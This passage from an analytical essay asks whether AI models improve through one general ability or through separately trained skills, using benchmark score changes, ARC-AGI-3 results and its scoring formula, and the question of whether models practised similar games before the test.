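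The last row needs qualifying because raising $g$ also costs money. On Hoffmann's curve, lower loss requires more parameters and data, so less spending would slow progress in either case. But if tasks share one general ability, a company could spend its remaining money on whichever training raised $g$ most cheaply. If abilities must be trained separately, Burnham argues, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". He expects broad progress in that case too, but only while investment continues.

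### The evidence from specialised strengths

Burnham counts the "Claudiness" dimension as slight evidence for separate training. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The dimension was only borderline in Epoch AI's statistics, though, and the gap in mathematics later narrowed.

He considers the heavy spending on training environments potentially stronger evidence. Companies would have less reason to pay for a copy of each office program if one ability served every field, though they might still do so because practice in one program could improve a model's work in all of them. Their choice of what to buy is more informative. A company that only wanted to raise $g$ could use the cheapest tasks that worked, whatever the field. Paying about $300,000 for a replica of Slack makes more sense if the company also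 wants the model to be good at office software in particular.

A single ability should also make test scores move together from one model to the next. OpenAI's launch results let us compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise in capability changes the log-odds of success on each test by that rise times the test's steepness. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.)

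| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.84 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.16 |
| MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% | 0.08 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.02 |

For one ability to explain all four changes, scores on Terminal-Bench Science would have to rise about 100 times as fast as scores on LifeSciBench as that ability improved. The ratio would still be about 20 if a real gain of two points on LifeSciBench was lost in noise. It seems more likely that Astra improved much more at some kinds of work than at others. The first two tests could still share an ability, and the life science tests may depend more on facts that reasoning can't supply. OpenAI also chose which results to publish.

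There is less evidence about fields that get little direct training. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill rose sharply even without the security data, which is consistent with one general ability, though hacking is very similar to ordinary programming. Legible lettering in images is more consistent with separately trained abilities, since developers had to work on it directly.

### ARC-AGI-3

Testing models on unfamiliar problems is probably the best way to tell the explanations apart. In 2024, researchers gave language models Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and a disguised version that replaced the usual words with unfamiliar ones. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* reports that the best earlier model solved 57.6% of the ordinary puzzles, and that earlier models solved under 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of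 the disguised ones. So it could reason about the disguised puzzle, but it still did much better with familiar words.

The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, use much less familiar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes the latest version, a set of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and must work out both the rules and the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

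Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished it. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a typical successful person:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the person's number of actions and $a$ is the model's. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the testers stop it at that point. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count for nothing. A score below 1% therefore means that a model failed to finish most levels, while a score of 30% could come from a model that finished nearly all of them clumsily.

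When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored as high as 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 runs by the next two models. They often identified what a key did but not the rule behind it. They also treated new games as old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on tactics from those games. Sometimes a model beat the first level by luck, then applied the same wrong rules to the second. We would expect this reliance on familiar games if models could do only what they had practised.

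Six months after the launch, Astra nearly completed the test. The table shows scores on games that ARC Prize keeps private. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only what it writes in its replies. The other setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
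| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the December results.

Some of the early failure came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. With reasoning kept and long histories summarised, its score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts such settings if a company didn't develop them for this test and offers them to every user. But the setup can't explain everything, because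 Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording objects, rules and planned moves almost like algebra. When it could keep its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra appears to have worked out rules and then applied them, which GPT-5.5 did not do.

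### Whether Astra had practised similar games

Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has stated whether Astra's training included similar games. OpenAI says its changes to the test setup don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this statement covers the settings, not the training data. ARC Prize aims to rank only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, and it keeps 110 of the 135 games private. However, it can't inspect a company's training data, and a developer could still generate thousands of games similar to the private ones.

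*ARC-AGI-3* says that leading models had probably trained on a dense sample of tasks like those in the two earlier ARC tests, whether or not their developers intended it. In one run, Gemini 3 Deep Think named the colours that the tests assign to particular numbers, although the prompt used only the numbers and didn't mention ARC. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the model will always have practised something fairly similar to a "new" one.

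Astra may have needed few moves because it learns quickly, or because it had practised on thousands of similar games, which the people in the comparison had not seen. It scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", as long as the setup carried its earlier work forward. Practice on many similar games could explain this score, because a well-practised model needs less reasoning. However, the run cost more than the one at maximum effort, so Astra may have done its reasoning in visible text instead.

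A system built for the ARC-AGI tests can do well on them without being good at law, medicine or much else. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, a higher score than Astra's in the standard setup, though on a different private set of games. On the older ARC-AGI-2, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%.

But targeted work doesn't always carry over even to another game. During early testing, researchers wrote helper software with three of the public games in mind. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. It is therefore impressive that Astra handled nearly all of 55 private games with no software written for them.

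The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, also calls Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust Astra's models of these games are, and he expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize likewise says that the games are closed-ended and predictable, and that a perfect score wouldn't prove human-level general intelligence.

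Astra's score rules out a strict version of the separate-training explanation, in which a model can do only the exact tasks it has practised. A looser version is still possible, in which Astra trained on many small games and learned from them how to approach a new one.

### Whether enough separate tasks can add up to generality

That looser version is close to a third view, in which a model becomes general because its developers train it on so many separate tasks. Burnham quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning in the training data. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle. It is still unclear whether each addition makes the next one easier.

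A small experiment from 2023 shows how training on many separate tasks could produce one general ability. Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next value in a series of examples, where a hidden formula linked inputs to outputs. Each formula was a separate task. Networks trained on few formulas treated every new series as if it followed a formula they already knew, much as GPT-5.5 treated new games as Tetris. With enough formulas, on the order of ten thousand, the networks began to work out formulas they had never seen. The variety of tasks was enough to produce this general method without anyone adding it to the training. However, all the formulas were of the same simple kind, so they differed from one another much less than accountancy differs from nursing.

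Weak transfer between many fields could also add up. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50 fields, and training on each field raises the model's score by 10 points in that field and by 1 point in every other. An experiment that trained the model on one field and tested it on another would find a gain of 1 point, which is easy to miss. But each of the 50 fields would gain 49 points from the others, for a total gain of 59, and a 51st field that the developer ignored would gain 50. To someone who saw only the scores, this would look like one general ability, even though the developer had trained the model on 50 separate fields.

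This arithmetic holds only if the small gains add up. If training in all 50 fields taught the model the same habit, such as checking its work, most of the benefit would come from the first few. Later fields would add little beyond their own direct gains, and developers would again have to work on each improvement separately.

Developers could test the third view with their training records. If broad coverage produces generality, each new field should need less training than the one before to reach the same standard, whereas if training is separate, the fiftieth field should need about as much as the fifth. No major developer seems to have published these figures.
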